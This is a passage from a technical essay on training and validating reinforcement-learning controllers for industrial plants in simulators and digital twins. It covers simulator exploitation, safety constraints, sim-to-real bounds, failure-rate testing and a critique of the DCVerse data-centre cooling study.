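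The "factorial" part deals with plants that have many valves. Ten valves with five moves each have almost 9.8 million joint actions, but the algorithm has only 50 moves to consider if it can treat the valves separately. Doing so probably misses some moves that help only in combination. Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2020) combined this factorisation with a faster kernel approximation in *Scalable reinforcement learning for plant-wide control of vinyl acetate monomer process*. They report that the agent made more product than a state-of-the-art model-based controller and otherwise performed comparably.

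Zhu and colleagues say that their method learned "without any knowledge of the model", yet it learned in a commercial plant simulator. Both statements are true because a model-free algorithm uses only the states and rewards that the simulator returns, not the equations that produce them. Somebody still had to write those equations. Control Global reports that work on the ENEOS butadiene tower also began with a dynamic simulator, built from plant data. A claim that an agent learns "without predefined models" may therefore mean only that the algorithm needs no model as an input. The agent's policy still depends on the simulator's accuracy as much as any other policy trained there.

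The phrase can also mean that there was no simulator at all. Takami, Asahizawa and Matsubara (2020), in *Applying Reinforcement Learning to Real Equipment System for Process Control*, trained KDPP directly on a rig with three water tanks, one above another. The agent moved a valve feeding the top tank by −3, −1, 0, 1 or 3 percentage points every two seconds, and tried to hold the bottom tank at 30 per cent. Its reward was

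$$R=0.1\,(30-|L-30|)$$

where $L$ is the bottom tank's level in per cent. The reward is 3 on target and zero when the tank is empty. Each trial began with an empty bottom tank and lasted 200 steps, and training stopped after 30 trials, about four hours in all.

The trained agent that read the instruments four times per step settled the level in 82 seconds, against 208 for a PID controller. The version that read them once per step never settled reliably. The PID controller held a more accurate average level afterwards (29.96 per cent, against 31.36 for the agent), and its overshoot suggests that better tuning might have narrowed the gap in speed. Two of the three authors worked at Yokogawa and the third at the Nara Institute, so the method's developers were testing it themselves. The test shows that training without a simulator is possible, but on a rig that the team could drain and refill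 30 times, which nobody would do with the distillation tower.

### Turning objectives and limits into numbers

A reward combines everything the operators want into one number, so someone has to decide how many degrees of shortfall in water temperature count as much as one euro. The heating-network developers kept the true costs in money and weighted only the other terms, using the existing rule-based controller as a reference. For a polymerisation reactor, the reward in *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* includes a high penalty for breaking a process constraint. It also penalises large control moves, because abrupt moves can damage the actuators.

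With such a penalty, a well-trained agent will still take the bad action if it adds more to the score than the penalty subtracts. *Real time Optimization of Industrial Processes using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) similarly notes that reinforcement learning in its original form pursues the highest score and must be modified before it can handle limits on the state.

A *hard limit*, such as the clamp on the level set-point, changes the agent's command before it reaches the plant. If the agent outputs a set-point of 63 per cent and the limit is 60, the plant receives 60, however inaccurate the simulator was.

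An *action mask* removes options from the agent's list of actions before it chooses. In the heating network, the mask prevents the agent from switching off a heat and power unit that has run for less than three hours. If the policy gives "off" a probability of 0.5 and the two running temperatures 0.3 and 0.2, the mask sets "off" to zero and rescales the others to 0.6 and 0.4. This keeps the unit running but doesn't train the agent to limit wear. In simulation, the mean runtime was 4.4 hours, close to the three-hour minimum, compared with 15.6 hours under the rule-based controller.

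*Projection onto a safe set* is useful when the permissible action depends on the state of the plant. It replaces the agent's proposal $u_{\text{prop}}$ with the nearest action whose predicted result is safe:

$$u^{*}=\arg\min_u\ \|u-u_{\text{prop}}\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \hat x_{t+1}(x_t,u)\in\mathcal{S}$$

Suppose the level in the tower is 58 per cent, the upper limit of the safe set $\mathcal{S}$ is 60, and a model predicts that each extra unit of feed will raise the level by 0.5 points before the next decision. The agent proposes six more units, which would bring the predicted level to 61, so the projection reduces the increase to four. If each unit actually raises the level by 0.8 points, the corrected action still brings it to 61.2. The projection is only as reliable as the model's prediction, and if the model comes from the training simulator, the same error can affect both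 the agent and its safeguard.

As a further safeguard, the heating network switches to the rule-based controller, but only after the storage temperature has left its permitted range. *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) lists other methods that researchers have tried in data centres, including correcting actions after the policy has chosen them and using Lyapunov methods, which require some measure of distance from stable operation to keep falling.

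Any limits that will apply on the plant should also apply during training. Otherwise the agent learns the value of actions that the plant will never receive. But if the agent receives no penalty for hitting a clamp, it may learn to push against it constantly.

### Why the agent goes where the model is worst

Suppose that running the tower nearer its level limit saves 10 an hour, and that each violation costs 100. In the simulator, violations occur at a rate of 5 per cent an hour, so the agent gains

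$$10-0.05\times100=5$$

an hour. If the true rate is 20 per cent, it loses 10 an hour. The break-even rate is 10 per cent, and the simulator has put the agent on the wrong side of it.

This would be a matter of bad luck if the agent chose its margin at random, but it searches for the margin with the highest simulated reward. The table adds two safer margins, with invented figures:

| Margin | Saving per hour | Simulated violation rate | Simulated gain | True violation rate | True gain |
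|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| Medium | 5 | 1% | 4 | 2% | 3 |
| Narrow | 10 | 5% | 5 | 20% | −10 |

The simulator is almost right at the wide and medium margins, where operators have kept the tower for years and records are plentiful, but it is badly wrong at the narrow margin, where there are few. The largest savings are also at the narrow margin, so the agent runs the tower there. The simulator's average error over past operation would barely reflect this problem, because the tower spent almost none of that time near the limit.

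The search causes a second bias even when the simulator's errors average out to zero. If ten ways of running at the narrow margin all have a true violation rate of 20 per cent, the simulator will overestimate the rate for some and underestimate it for others. The agent picks the one that looks safest, which is probably the one with the largest underestimate. With more training, the agent finds that one more reliably.

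In the table, the simulator ranks the margins narrow, medium, wide, but the true order is medium, wide, narrow. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that a model with low prediction error can still reverse the true ranking of policies in this way.

Developers could raise the penalty in training above the real cost of a violation. In this example, any penalty above 125 moves the agent to the medium margin. But developers would need to know how wrong the simulator was to calculate that threshold, and too high a penalty would sacrifice savings where the simulator was right.

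Policies can fail outside the simulator they were trained in. In *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, Singh (2026) studied a published neural network that predicts how a four-legged robot moves. Singh trained policies in this network and in similar simulators, then ran them in a separate physics model. There, policies from every simulator that Singh had trained from scratch fell or stood still. Only the released network and lightly altered copies of it produced policies that walked.

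One possible explanation is that the released recording contains 200 seconds of walking and no falls, a gap that should be familiar to anyone who has cleaned data from a plant historian. A separate network, trained only on recorded states, predicts when the robot has fallen, so a simulated episode ends in a fall only if that network detects one.

The simulator's accuracy was a poor guide to whether policies trained in it would walk. Singh also fine-tuned 18 copies of the released simulator on data from the physics model. All 18 predicted better than the original both one and eight steps ahead, yet 13 of them produced failing policies. These results alone can't show whether the policies failed because they exploited errors in the simulator or because the simulator was poor for training. Singh, an independent researcher working alone, used a hand-built physics model to stand in for reality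 and tested nothing on hardware.

Researchers disagree about how often agents exploit a simulator's errors. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, write that powerful optimisers "inevitably exploit minor model inaccuracies". *Dream-MPC* (2026) found only small differences between predicted and actual reward on a standard task, swinging up a two-link pendulum. It attributes this to planning only a short way ahead and replanning at every step, which gives errors little time to build up. "Inevitably" is therefore too strong, but errors have much more time to build up when an agent trains on week-long episodes of 3,360 uncorrected steps.

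### Remedies and what they cost

*Randomising the simulator* gives the agent a slightly different plant in each episode, such as one with a different heat-transfer coefficient or valve delay. The agent can then no longer rely on one particular error in the simulator and has to do well on average. If half of the simulated towers have a violation rate of 5 per cent at the narrow margin and half have 20 per cent, the average is 12.5 per cent and the expected gain is −2.5, so the agent avoids that margin.

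The result depends heavily on the mix of simulated towers, though. If only one in ten has the 20 per cent rate, the average falls to 6.5 per cent and the narrow margin appears profitable again, with a gain of 3.5. Wider ranges protect against more errors, but they lengthen training and tend to produce a policy that is too cautious for the actual tower. Varying the heat-transfer coefficients, over any range, does not correct for equations that omit the flooding mechanism.

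*Ensembles* estimate where the simulator is unreliable. Developers train several models on the same records from different starting weights, and subtract a multiple of their disagreement from the reward:

$$\tilde r(x,u)=r(x,u)-\lambda\,\sigma(x,u)$$

where $\sigma$ is the spread of the predictions and $\lambda$ sets how much it matters. The robot simulator that Singh audited has a version of this with five outputs. Its disagreement ranked the errors well, with a rank correlation of 0.90 over 100 steps, so it did know roughly where it was worse. It was much too confident about the amount. Only 4.6 per cent of outcomes fell within one predicted standard deviation, where a calibrated estimate would contain 68 per cent. Developers therefore can't read $\sigma$ as a distance from the truth, and have to choose $\lambda$ by some other means. The method also costs computing time. On Singh's 2017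 laptop, one network took under an hour to train and the five-output version about four and a half.

A more serious problem is that models trained on the same data can agree and still be wrong, as the vinyl acetate models of Dake and colleagues were. Their false optima lay inside the range of the training data, so keeping the optimiser close to familiar conditions wouldn't have removed them. A model with the correct form of the reaction equations did better, losing only 1.28 per cent of the profit when fitted to roughly 0.25 per cent of the data with 1 per cent sensor noise.

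*Pessimism* goes further than a deduction. MOReL (Kidambi et al., 2020) trains an ensemble of models on recorded data and marks a combination of state and action as unknown if the models' predictions differ by more than a threshold. An agent that tries an unknown combination in the simulator goes to a *halt state*, where it receives a low reward for the rest of the episode, so it learns to stay where the models agree. If the narrow margin is marked as unknown, the agent never receives the gain of 5.

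However, the agent can't discover improvements outside the records, even safe ones. The threshold is also hard to set because a strict one halts ordinary operation and a loose one lets the agent exploit the model again. MOReL also doesn't help with the wrong-sign model of the tower from the previous section. Every network trained on those records would learn that opening the steam valve cools the tray, so their predictions would agree.

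Dann and colleagues propose training the simulator with an adversarial policy that searches for behaviour on which the simulator's errors matter most. Training then concentrates on reducing those errors. They report that this cut prediction error in the important regions by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2 on continuous control tasks. The difficulty for a tower is getting the data, because the method will probably need measurements near the limit, where engineers are least willing to take them.

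*Offline learning* dispenses with the simulator and learns the policy from the historian directly. Many such methods estimate $Q$ from each recorded step, using

$$Q(x,u)\leftarrow r+\gamma\max_{u'}Q(x',u')$$

where $x'$ is the state that followed. The maximum runs over every action, including those that no operator ever took in that state. Some of these will have estimates that are much too high, and the formula selects exactly those. In a simulator the agent would try the action and get a disappointing reward, but a fixed set of records can't correct it. Offline algorithms therefore keep the policy close to what operators did, or deliberately lower the value of unfamiliar actions.

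The heating-network team plans to try offline learning to depend less on a detailed simulator. But an agent trained this way can mostly only combine the operators' better actions, and a hidden disturbance such as the cold feed can distort what it learns, just as it distorts a fitted model.

### Agents that nobody trained on the plant

Language-model agents usually skip this process. Developers take an existing model, describe the plant and its objectives in a prompt, and give it tools for reading measurements and proposing set-points. The model was trained on text and general tasks, so it has not picked up habits from errors in one tower's simulator.

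The same bias can return through the agent's tools. If the agent can run the simulated plant, it may test fifty set-points and recommend the one with the best simulated result. Like training, this search favours set-points that the simulator overrates.

The prompt also replaces the reward, and it is far less precise. "Save steam without risking the level limit" doesn't specify whether a 5 per cent chance of a violation is acceptable in return for saving 10 an hour. Developers have to test how the agent acts on such an instruction, and new wording or a new version of the model can change its behaviour even if they retrain nothing. They can also train a language model further on simulated episodes with a reward, but it can then exploit the simulator's errors like any other trained policy.

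## What theory says a simulated result proves

An agent that earns a total reward of 80 in the simulated tower will earn a different total on the real one. The *simulation lemma*, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced in 2002, gives an upper limit on that difference if the model's error has a known limit.

### How small errors add up

The lemma measures the model's error at its worst point:

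$$\alpha=\max_{x,u}\ D_{TV}\big(\hat p(\cdot\mid x,u),\ p(\cdot\mid x,u)\big)$$

As before, $p$ is the plant's true response to action $u$ in state $x$, and $\hat p$ is the model's prediction. $D_{TV}$ is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that $p$ and $\hat p$ assign to the same event. If the model predicts a 1 per cent chance that the level will pass its limit before the next decision, and the true chance is 3 per cent, the distance for that state and action is at least 0.02. The maximum is taken over every state and every action, including those that nobody has tried.

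Now run the same policy in the model and the plant, side by side from the same start. With suitably matched random draws, the two part company at each decision with probability at most $\alpha$, so after $t$ decisions they are still together with probability at least $(1-\alpha)^t$. If $\alpha=0.02$, that falls to about one half after 35 decisions, or just under nine hours at one decision every 15 minutes. From the moment they part, the proof assumes the worst. The simulated plant earns the largest possible reward, $R$, at every step, and the real one earns $-R$. The gap in total reward is then at most

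$$\sum_{t}\gamma^t\left[1-(1-\alpha)^t\right]2R\ \le\ \sum_{t}\gamma^t\,t\,\alpha\,2R\ =\ \frac{2\gamma R\alpha}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

This is the form that Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020), in *MOReL*, prove:

$$J(\pi,\hat M)\ \le\ J(\pi,M)+\frac{2\gamma R\alpha}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

$J$ is the expected discounted total reward of policy $\pi$, $\hat M$ is the model, $M$ is the plant and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The original lemma has rewards between 0 and 1, which halves the limit for $R=1$. The full theorem also has a term for errors in the model's starting conditions, which is zero here. In MOReL, $\alpha$ covers only the state-action pairs where the method can guarantee the model's accuracy, because any other pair sends the agent to the halt state. An ordinary simulator has no halt state, so its $\alpha$ has to cover every pair.

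With $R=1$, $\gamma=0.99$ and $\alpha=0.02$, the limit is

$$\frac{2\times0.99\times1\times0.02}{0.01^2}=396$$

The largest possible return is $1/(1-0.99)=100$ and the smallest is −100, so two returns can differ by at most 200. A limit of 396 therefore guarantees nothing, even though the model's probabilities were never off by more than two percentage points for any event at any step. Lowering the limit to 10 requires an $\alpha$ of about 0.0005, or 0.05 percentage points.

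The squared term makes such a guarantee harder to obtain for agents that plan further ahead. With $\gamma=0.999$ the largest return is 1,000, so a limit of one tenth of that requires $\alpha$ to be about 0.00005. The heating-network agent used its storage tank poorly, partly because it undervalued later rewards. A higher $\gamma$ might have corrected this, but the guarantee would then have required a far more accurate simulator.

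### Why ordinary records cannot supply α

The historian contains only what happened, so it may miss the case that determines $\alpha$, which is a maximum over everything that could happen. Dann and colleagues point out that a model can be 99 per cent accurate on average and still fail on one crucial transition, and that a model which reproduces the behaviour of one policy can still be wrong in states that policy rarely visits. The way the operators run the tower is one such policy. If they have never fully opened the steam valve with the base nearly flooded, no average over their records includes the model's error in that situation.

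Zhang and colleagues apply the MOReL theorem to a digital twin of a data centre's cooling system, and define $\alpha$ as the maximum over all states and actions. From calibration, they report mean percentage errors ranging from 0.50 per cent for the temperature of the returning chilled water to 2.89 per cent for pump power. These are good results, but none can be used as $\alpha$, because they are averages over recorded operation and compare temperatures and power rather than probabilities.

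Zhang and colleagues argue that physical laws make $\alpha$ much smaller and that new sensor data shrink it further. The first claim is plausible, but no measurement supports it. The second is true only for the states the new data cover, so data from another year of routine cooling would not reduce the error in states the plant has not visited. They also note that their framework still lacks a rigorous theory.

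A better algorithm can't fully make up for the missing records either. Kidambi and colleagues construct a problem in which the best policy spends a small share of its discounted time on combinations absent from the data, and prove a minimum loss for any policy learned from those data alone, whatever the algorithm. With $\gamma=0.99$ and rewards up to 1, a share of 0.2 per cent gives a modest minimum loss of 1.1 out of a possible 100.

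### The reply that worst cases are rare

Engineers can fairly object that no serious twin errs in the most damaging direction at every step. Total variation also counts errors that don't affect a policy's value. Dann and colleagues give the example of a television showing static in the background. A model that leaves out the static predicts the scene badly but gives every policy exactly the right value.

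Experiments give the objection some support. When Kidambi and colleagues trained simulated robots in their pessimistic models, the predicted return stayed close to the actual return. Without the pessimism, training went well at first, but on three of the four robots performance could fall quickly after a few hundred updates. So the gap between predicted and actual return was usually far below the theoretical limit until further optimisation widened it.

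Part of the looseness is just algebra. The derivation above replaced $1-(1-\alpha)^t$ with $t\alpha$, which passes 1 after 50 steps when $\alpha=0.02$, although no probability can. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, keep the exact expression. Scaled to rewards between $-R$ and $R$, their limit is

$$2R\left[\frac{1}{1-\gamma}-\frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-\alpha)}\right]$$

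For the same numbers, this gives 133 instead of 396. That is at least below 200, but it is not enough to justify deploying an agent.

Lobel and Parr also prove that no smaller limit holds in general, using an example with only two states. In terms of the tower, the simulated plant earns 1 at every decision for ever. The real plant does the same, except that each decision carries a 2 per cent chance of a shutdown from which it never recovers. The simulated value is 100 and the real value is about 34. A modeller could produce such a gap just by forgetting to include a trip. Operators who met that trip every 50 decisions would notice it within a day, so it would stay hidden only if it occurred in operating conditions that the agent reaches and they don't. The exact formula helps least where a guarantee would be useful. For a gap of 10, it relaxes the required $\alpha$ only from 0.00051 to 0.00053.

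Tighter limits need further assumptions. *Dynamics* here means the rule that takes the plant from one state to the next. *On Training in Imagination* (2026) measures how far a prediction is from the truth, so being wrong by a tenth of a degree counts for less than being wrong by ten. This suits deterministic simulators, for which total variation is useless: a predicted 81.0 degrees and an actual 81.1 don't overlap at all, so the distance is 1. But the result requires

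$$\gamma L_f(1+L_\pi)<1$$

where $L_f$ is the most that the next state can move per unit change in the present state or action, and $L_\pi$ is the most that the action can move per unit change in the state. A tower's level fails this almost at once. If the flows stay the same, a base that is 1 centimetre fuller now will be 1 centimetre fuller at the next decision, so $L_f$ is at least 1. With $\gamma=0.99$, the policy may then correct only about 1 per cent of a level error at each decision. The formula treats any reaction to the state as a way for errors to grow, whereas a good level controller reacts in order to shrink them.

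A second approach averages the error over the states that a particular policy visits in simulation. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) uses a version of this. For costs between 0 and 1 per step, equal starting conditions and $\gamma=0.99$, the gap in total cost between simulator and plant is at most 9,900 times the average error. Suppose a policy spends 1 per cent of its time in states where the error is 0.5, and the rest where the model is exact. Its average error is 0.005, so the limit is 49.5, falling to zero if the policy avoids those states. This is a much fairer way to judge an agent, but it still requires knowing the plant's true response wherever the agent goes.

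*Quantification of Sim2Real Gap via Neural Simulation Gap Function* (2025) and *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) try to supply that knowledge from a finite number of samples. Both assume a limit on how fast the simulator's error can change as the state changes. Suppose the predicted tray temperature is wrong by 1 degree at a level of 60 per cent, and this error can grow by at most 0.5 degrees for each further percentage point. At 80 per cent, the prediction is then wrong by at most 11 degrees. The weakness of this approach is that engineers would have to estimate the limit from data. A tower changes abruptly when it floods, and samples from normal levels don't show how abruptly.

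*Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (2025) tightens an earlier limit on the sim-to-real gap when training randomises over a finite set of clearly distinguishable simulators. The analysis assumes the real plant is one of these simulators, and the limit still grows with the cube of their number.

### What 3,000 clean runs establish

Developers usually rely on testing rather than on these limits. They run the finished policy many times in the twin and count the failures. If each run fails with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ runs is $(1-p)^n$. The 95 per cent upper limit on $p$ is the value at which a clean result would have only a 5 per cent chance:

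$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ln(1-p)=\ln 0.05\approx-3\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

The last step uses $\ln(1-p)\approx-p$, which is accurate for small $p$. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 3,000 clean runs the limit is 0.1 per cent per run. (The same arithmetic applies to failure-free periods at a real plant.)

The rule also implies that measuring $\alpha$ directly is infeasible. To rule out one missed event with a probability of 0.0005, engineers would need about 6,000 observations of the same action in the same state. At one decision every 15 minutes, this would take two months even if every decision repeated that action in that state, and it would cover only one combination of state and action.

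The runs have to be independent, which is easy to get wrong. If 3,000 simulated weeks all replay the weather from one year of records, they contain only 52 different weeks of weather, so the limit for failures that depend on the weather is nearer to 3/52, or about 6 per cent.

Independent runs are still runs of the twin. Suppose that 1 per cent of real operation lies in conditions that the twin lacks, such as a stuck gauge during a feed change, and that the agent fails in half of those cases. They alone contribute $0.01\times0.5=0.5$ per cent, five times the limit that the 3,000 clean runs seemed to establish. In general,

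$$p_{\text{plant}}=(1-q)\,p_{\text{twin}}+q f$$

where $q$ is the share of real operation that the twin lacks and $f$ is the failure rate there. This assumes that the twin is exactly right about everything else. More runs reduce only the first term:

| Clean simulated runs | 95% limit in the twin | Limit with the missing conditions included |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 1.49% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.60% |
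| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.51% |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 0.50% |

Going from 3,000 runs to 3 million takes a thousand times as much computing and lowers the final figure by a tenth of a percentage point. The second term doesn't contain $n$, so more runs don't reduce it.

In practice nobody knows $q$ or $f$, and neither can be measured in the twin. A cautious engineer would set $f$ to 1 and try to put an upper bound on $q$ by observing the live plant. If 300 independent shifts pass without leaving the simulated range, the rule of three puts $q$ below 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. But operators ran those shifts, so the bound may not hold for the agent, which may take the tower into operating conditions they avoided.

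### Choosing the best of many policies

Developers rarely test just one policy. Zhang and colleagues recommend training many policies in the twin, with different algorithms and settings, and keeping the best. They argue that the chosen policy is guaranteed to do at least as well as any other in the set. This is true by definition within one fixed environment, but the guarantee doesn't hold when developers choose the policy in the twin and deploy it in the plant.

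If 100 policies would each save 3 per cent of the tower's energy, and the twin's estimate for each is wrong by a random amount with a standard deviation of one percentage point, the highest estimate will be about 2.5 standard deviations above the average. The winner will therefore appear to save 5.5 per cent. That published figure is nearly double the true saving, even though the developers have done nothing dishonest and the winner is no worse than the rest. With ten policies, the winner would appear to save 4.5 per cent.

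Some overstatement of this kind comes from luck in a small number of runs, and fresh runs of the winning policy will remove it. Some also comes from errors in the twin's model, which inflate that policy's score every time, so fresh runs in the same twin won't remove that part.

The rule of three also fails when developers choose a policy because it had no failures in testing. A policy with a true failure rate of 0.1 per cent has a 5 per cent chance of completing 3,000 runs without a failure. Among 100 such policies, about five will do so, and the developers will naturally pick one of those. The 95 per cent limit applies only if they choose a policy first and then test it on a new set of runs.

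If the twin's estimate of each candidate's value is off by at most $\varepsilon$, the selected candidate is at most $2\varepsilon$ worse than the best, because the estimate can be $\varepsilon$ too low for the best candidate and $\varepsilon$ too high for the selected one. Lobel and Parr derive this factor of two for policies trained in an approximate model. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) derives it for picking from a list, and adds that the choice is certain to be right if the best candidate is truly better than the next by more than $2\varepsilon$.

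The data-centre twin shows how demanding that condition is. One strategy saved 3.08 per cent in the twin and the other 4.09 per cent, a difference of about one percentage point, while the twin's average error on total cooling power was 1.86 per cent. Errors that affect both strategies equally cancel in the comparison, so the ranking may well be right, but the calibration figures don't show how much of the error cancels.

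### Checking an agent in the twin that trained it

In the same project, one twin trains the policies, tunes their settings, filters out the bad ones and ranks the rest. In the proposed live system, it would also preview each action before the equipment carries it out. These checks catch many faults, including training that failed to converge and policies that break limits the twin represents correctly, but they can't catch faults in a policy that come from errors in the twin itself.

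The wrong-sign model of the tower is the extreme case. An agent trained in it would pass all 3,000 checks in the same model but still turn the steam valve the wrong way on the real tower.

If there is a 10 per cent chance that a twin omits the mechanism by which the tower floods, there is still a 10 per cent chance that a flood-prone agent passes the check for this reason, because the agent is both trained and checked without that mechanism. Adding a second model with an independent 10 per cent chance of the same omission would cut this to 1 per cent. Two models of one tower are seldom that independent. If engineers fit both to the same historian, both are affected by the missing instrument for cold feed, and the figure lies between 1 and 10 per cent. Even so, a second model built from different data or by different people, like the one in which Singh's robot policies failed, is likely to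 add more than another million runs of the first.

### Rejection and conditional guarantees

A simulated failure is stronger evidence than a simulated success. One flood refutes the claim that an agent handles every condition in the twin, but no number of clean runs can prove that it handles the plant. Even so, a simulated failure doesn't prove that the agent would fail in the plant, because the twin may predict worse outcomes than the plant would produce. The failure's credibility depends on which equations produced it. An overflow that follows from conservation of mass alone is hard to dispute. Rejecting a good agent loses some savings and requires another training run, but accepting a bad one is a worse mistake because it can wreck the tower.

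Theory can also guarantee that an agent will earn at least a certain reward if the twin's error stays below a certain limit wherever the agent goes. Engineers can use this condition to decide what to measure. MOReL's halt state makes the condition easier to meet, but the theorem still requires guaranteed accuracy in the region marked as known. The working version of the algorithm relies instead on agreement among several networks, which does not guarantee that accuracy.

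Tangri and Calliess take a different route and remove the simulator's accuracy from the conditions altogether. Their method, Dejavu, leaves the existing controller in charge of the plant and uses its records to estimate what a candidate trained in simulation would have cost. If the existing controller opens a valve with probability 0.2 in some state and the candidate would do so with probability 0.3, the costs that follow such an opening count 1.5 times. Over a sequence of decisions the weights multiply:

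$$\rho_{0:t}=\prod_{i=0}^{t}\frac{\tilde\pi(u_i\mid x_i)}{\pi(u_i\mid x_i)}$$

Here $\pi$ is the existing controller and $\tilde\pi$ the candidate. On average, the weighted costs equal the candidate's true cost in the plant, even though the candidate has not yet controlled it. The method calculates an upper confidence limit on that cost and accepts the candidate only if the limit is low enough. A poor simulator produces candidates that fail this test or need more plant data to pass it, but it doesn't raise the permitted chance of accepting an unsafe candidate.

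Developers will keep proposing new candidates, so the tests share a fixed total probability of error. In the simplest version, the first test gets half of this total, the second a sixth and the third a twelfth, and the shares never add up to more than the total. The experiments allowed a 7.5 per cent chance of error across all the tests and a 2.5 per cent chance that the initial controller was itself unsafe, so the probability that any deployed policy ever breaks the cost limit is at most 10 per cent.

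The conditions are strict. The existing controller has to choose at random, with known probabilities, among all the actions that the candidate might take. An ordinary PID loop always makes the same move in the same situation, so the ratio would have a zero denominator for any other move. The candidate also has to stay close to the existing controller, because the weights are multiplied together and ten weights of 1.5 give a product of about 58. Developers can't use the test data to train or choose the candidate. "Safe" here means an expected total cost below a limit, which doesn't rule out a rare disaster.

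Tangri and Calliess acknowledge two further limitations. First, the method assumes separate trajectories with a fixed distribution of starting states, and a plant whose dynamics never change. A distillation tower fits neither assumption, because it runs for months without a restart and its dynamics change as its heat exchangers foul. Second, the method needs a lot of data. In the experiments, it kept every environment within its cost limit and earned more reward than the other safe methods, but each "production" environment was itself a simulation, with a data budget of 10 million steps for two of the tasks and 1 million for the third. A tower making one decision every 15 minutes would take about 285 years to supply 10 million steps and about 28 years to supply 1 million.

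## Tests carried out only in simulation

Zhang and colleagues note in their review of the field that early studies of reinforcement learning in data centres mostly took place in simulated testbeds. Their own DCVerse study is a more elaborate simulated test. They trained agents to run the cooling system of a working data centre and report that the best one cut cooling energy by 4.09 per cent without breaching the temperature and humidity limits in the centre's service agreement.

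Both results come from the twin. The abstract mentions case studies "on a real-world data center cooling system", but the conclusion places them on "the digital twin" of that system, as does the experimental section. The real centre supplied the layout and the records for calibration. The paper does not report any agent's commands reaching a real fan or chiller.

### How the DCVerse test worked

The team came from Alibaba Group and Nanyang Technological University in Singapore. In the data centre they modelled, air-handling units blow cold air into enclosed aisles in front of the servers. Chilled water carries the heat from these units to chillers, and a second water loop carries it on to cooling towers. The agent sets the supply air temperature, the fan speed and, in one version, the chilled water temperature.

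Zhang and colleagues modelled the equipment from manufacturers' specifications and simulated the whole system in EnergyPlus, a widely used building-energy program. Calibrating such a simulation directly is slow because each new guess at the parameters requires another run. To speed this up, they trained a fast approximate model on EnergyPlus's predictions under varied control settings. After calibration against the centre's historical data, the mean error was 1.11 per cent for chiller power, 1.58 per cent for cooling load and 0.97 per cent for the temperature of the air returning from the servers. They don't say whether they measured these errors on data that they hadn't used for calibration.

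The team then trained its policies in this twin and discarded any that converged poorly, used too much energy or broke the limits. At the end, it compared two strategies. One controlled only the air-handling units and saved 3.08 per cent against a simulated rule-based controller. The joint strategy also controlled the chilled water and produced the 4.09 per cent saving. Throughout the evaluation, both kept the air entering the servers between 18 and 27°C and its relative humidity between 30 and 60 per cent.

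This perfect compliance is less impressive because only policies that had already complied reached the final comparison. The paper doesn't report how many policies were trained, how many were discarded for breaches or how long the evaluation lasted. It also doesn't specify whether the final comparison used different weather and server loads from the filtering. If they were the same, the comparison was very unlikely to reveal a breach.

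The calibration figures also support the compliance claim only indirectly. None of the six published errors is for the temperature or humidity of the air entering the servers. The closest is for the temperature of the returning air, averaged over the air-handling units, which can hide one overheated rack. If 99 racks receive air at 24°C and one receives it at 28°C, the average is 24.04°C. The twin may well predict the inlet conditions accurately, but the paper gives no figure for this.

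### A saving that depends on the chillers

Zhang and colleagues also used the twin to work out why the agents saved energy, which would be harder to do on real equipment. Both agents moved less air than the rule-based controller. A fan's power rises roughly with the cube of its speed, so a fan running 10 per cent slower uses about 27 per cent less power. The joint agent also set the chilled water to a lower temperature. Colder water can carry away the same heat with less flow, so the pumps used less power. The chillers used more, but in the twin the savings on fans and pumps outweighed the increase.

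In the real centre, the balance would depend on how much harder the chillers had to work. The table uses invented figures, with the rule-based controller's total set to 100:

| Equipment | Rule-based controller | Joint agent in the twin | Joint agent if the extra chiller power is twice as high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fans | 20 | 14 | 14 |
| Chilled-water pumps | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| Chillers | 60 | 63 | 66 |
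| Everything else | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 100 | 96 | 99 |

A saving of 4 per cent in the twin would become 1 per cent in the building. The chiller model would be wrong by 3 units out of 66, or about 4.5 per cent, at the water temperature the agent chooses. Its average error over the historical records could still be 1.11 per cent if those records include few hours with water that cold. This is plausible because the rule-based controller in the study doesn't actively adjust the water temperature, and a real centre run the same way would have few records of other values. The manufacturer's specifications do give the twin some basis for predicting chiller power at colder settings. Engineers could also test the prediction without deploying an agent, by running the real chilled water a degree or two colder for a few days.

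The size of the saving also depends on the comparison. Zhang and colleagues compared their agents with a conventional strategy simulated in the twin, not with the centre's recorded energy use. The 4.09 per cent is therefore a prediction of the centre's actual saving only if its operators already follow a similar strategy. An engineer might get part of the saving without an agent by slowing the fans by hand. The figure also covers only cooling, so if cooling used a quarter of the site's electricity, the whole site would save about 1 per cent.

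Other simulated savings in the paper's review range from 3 per cent for a tropical data centre at full load to 15 per cent for a system tested with data from a Singapore computing centre. These studies used different buildings and cooling systems, so the figures can't show which agent is best.

The test also left out much of the proposed safety procedure. In the full design, the twin previews each action using live data, and an engineer can then approve the action, change it or fall back on a cautious policy. The paper reports no trial of this live procedure and no instance of an engineer approving or rejecting an action. The engineer's check is optional in the published algorithm. One way to test this check would be to mix some bad actions with good ones and count how many of the bad ones the engineer stopped.

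Zhang and colleagues rate their framework "high" for safety and the alternatives "low", but they base these ratings on theoretical arguments, without a measured comparison. They acknowledge that the framework still needs trials in a range of large real data centres, and algorithms that account for the digital twin's uncertainty.

### A drifting sensor in a simulated kiln

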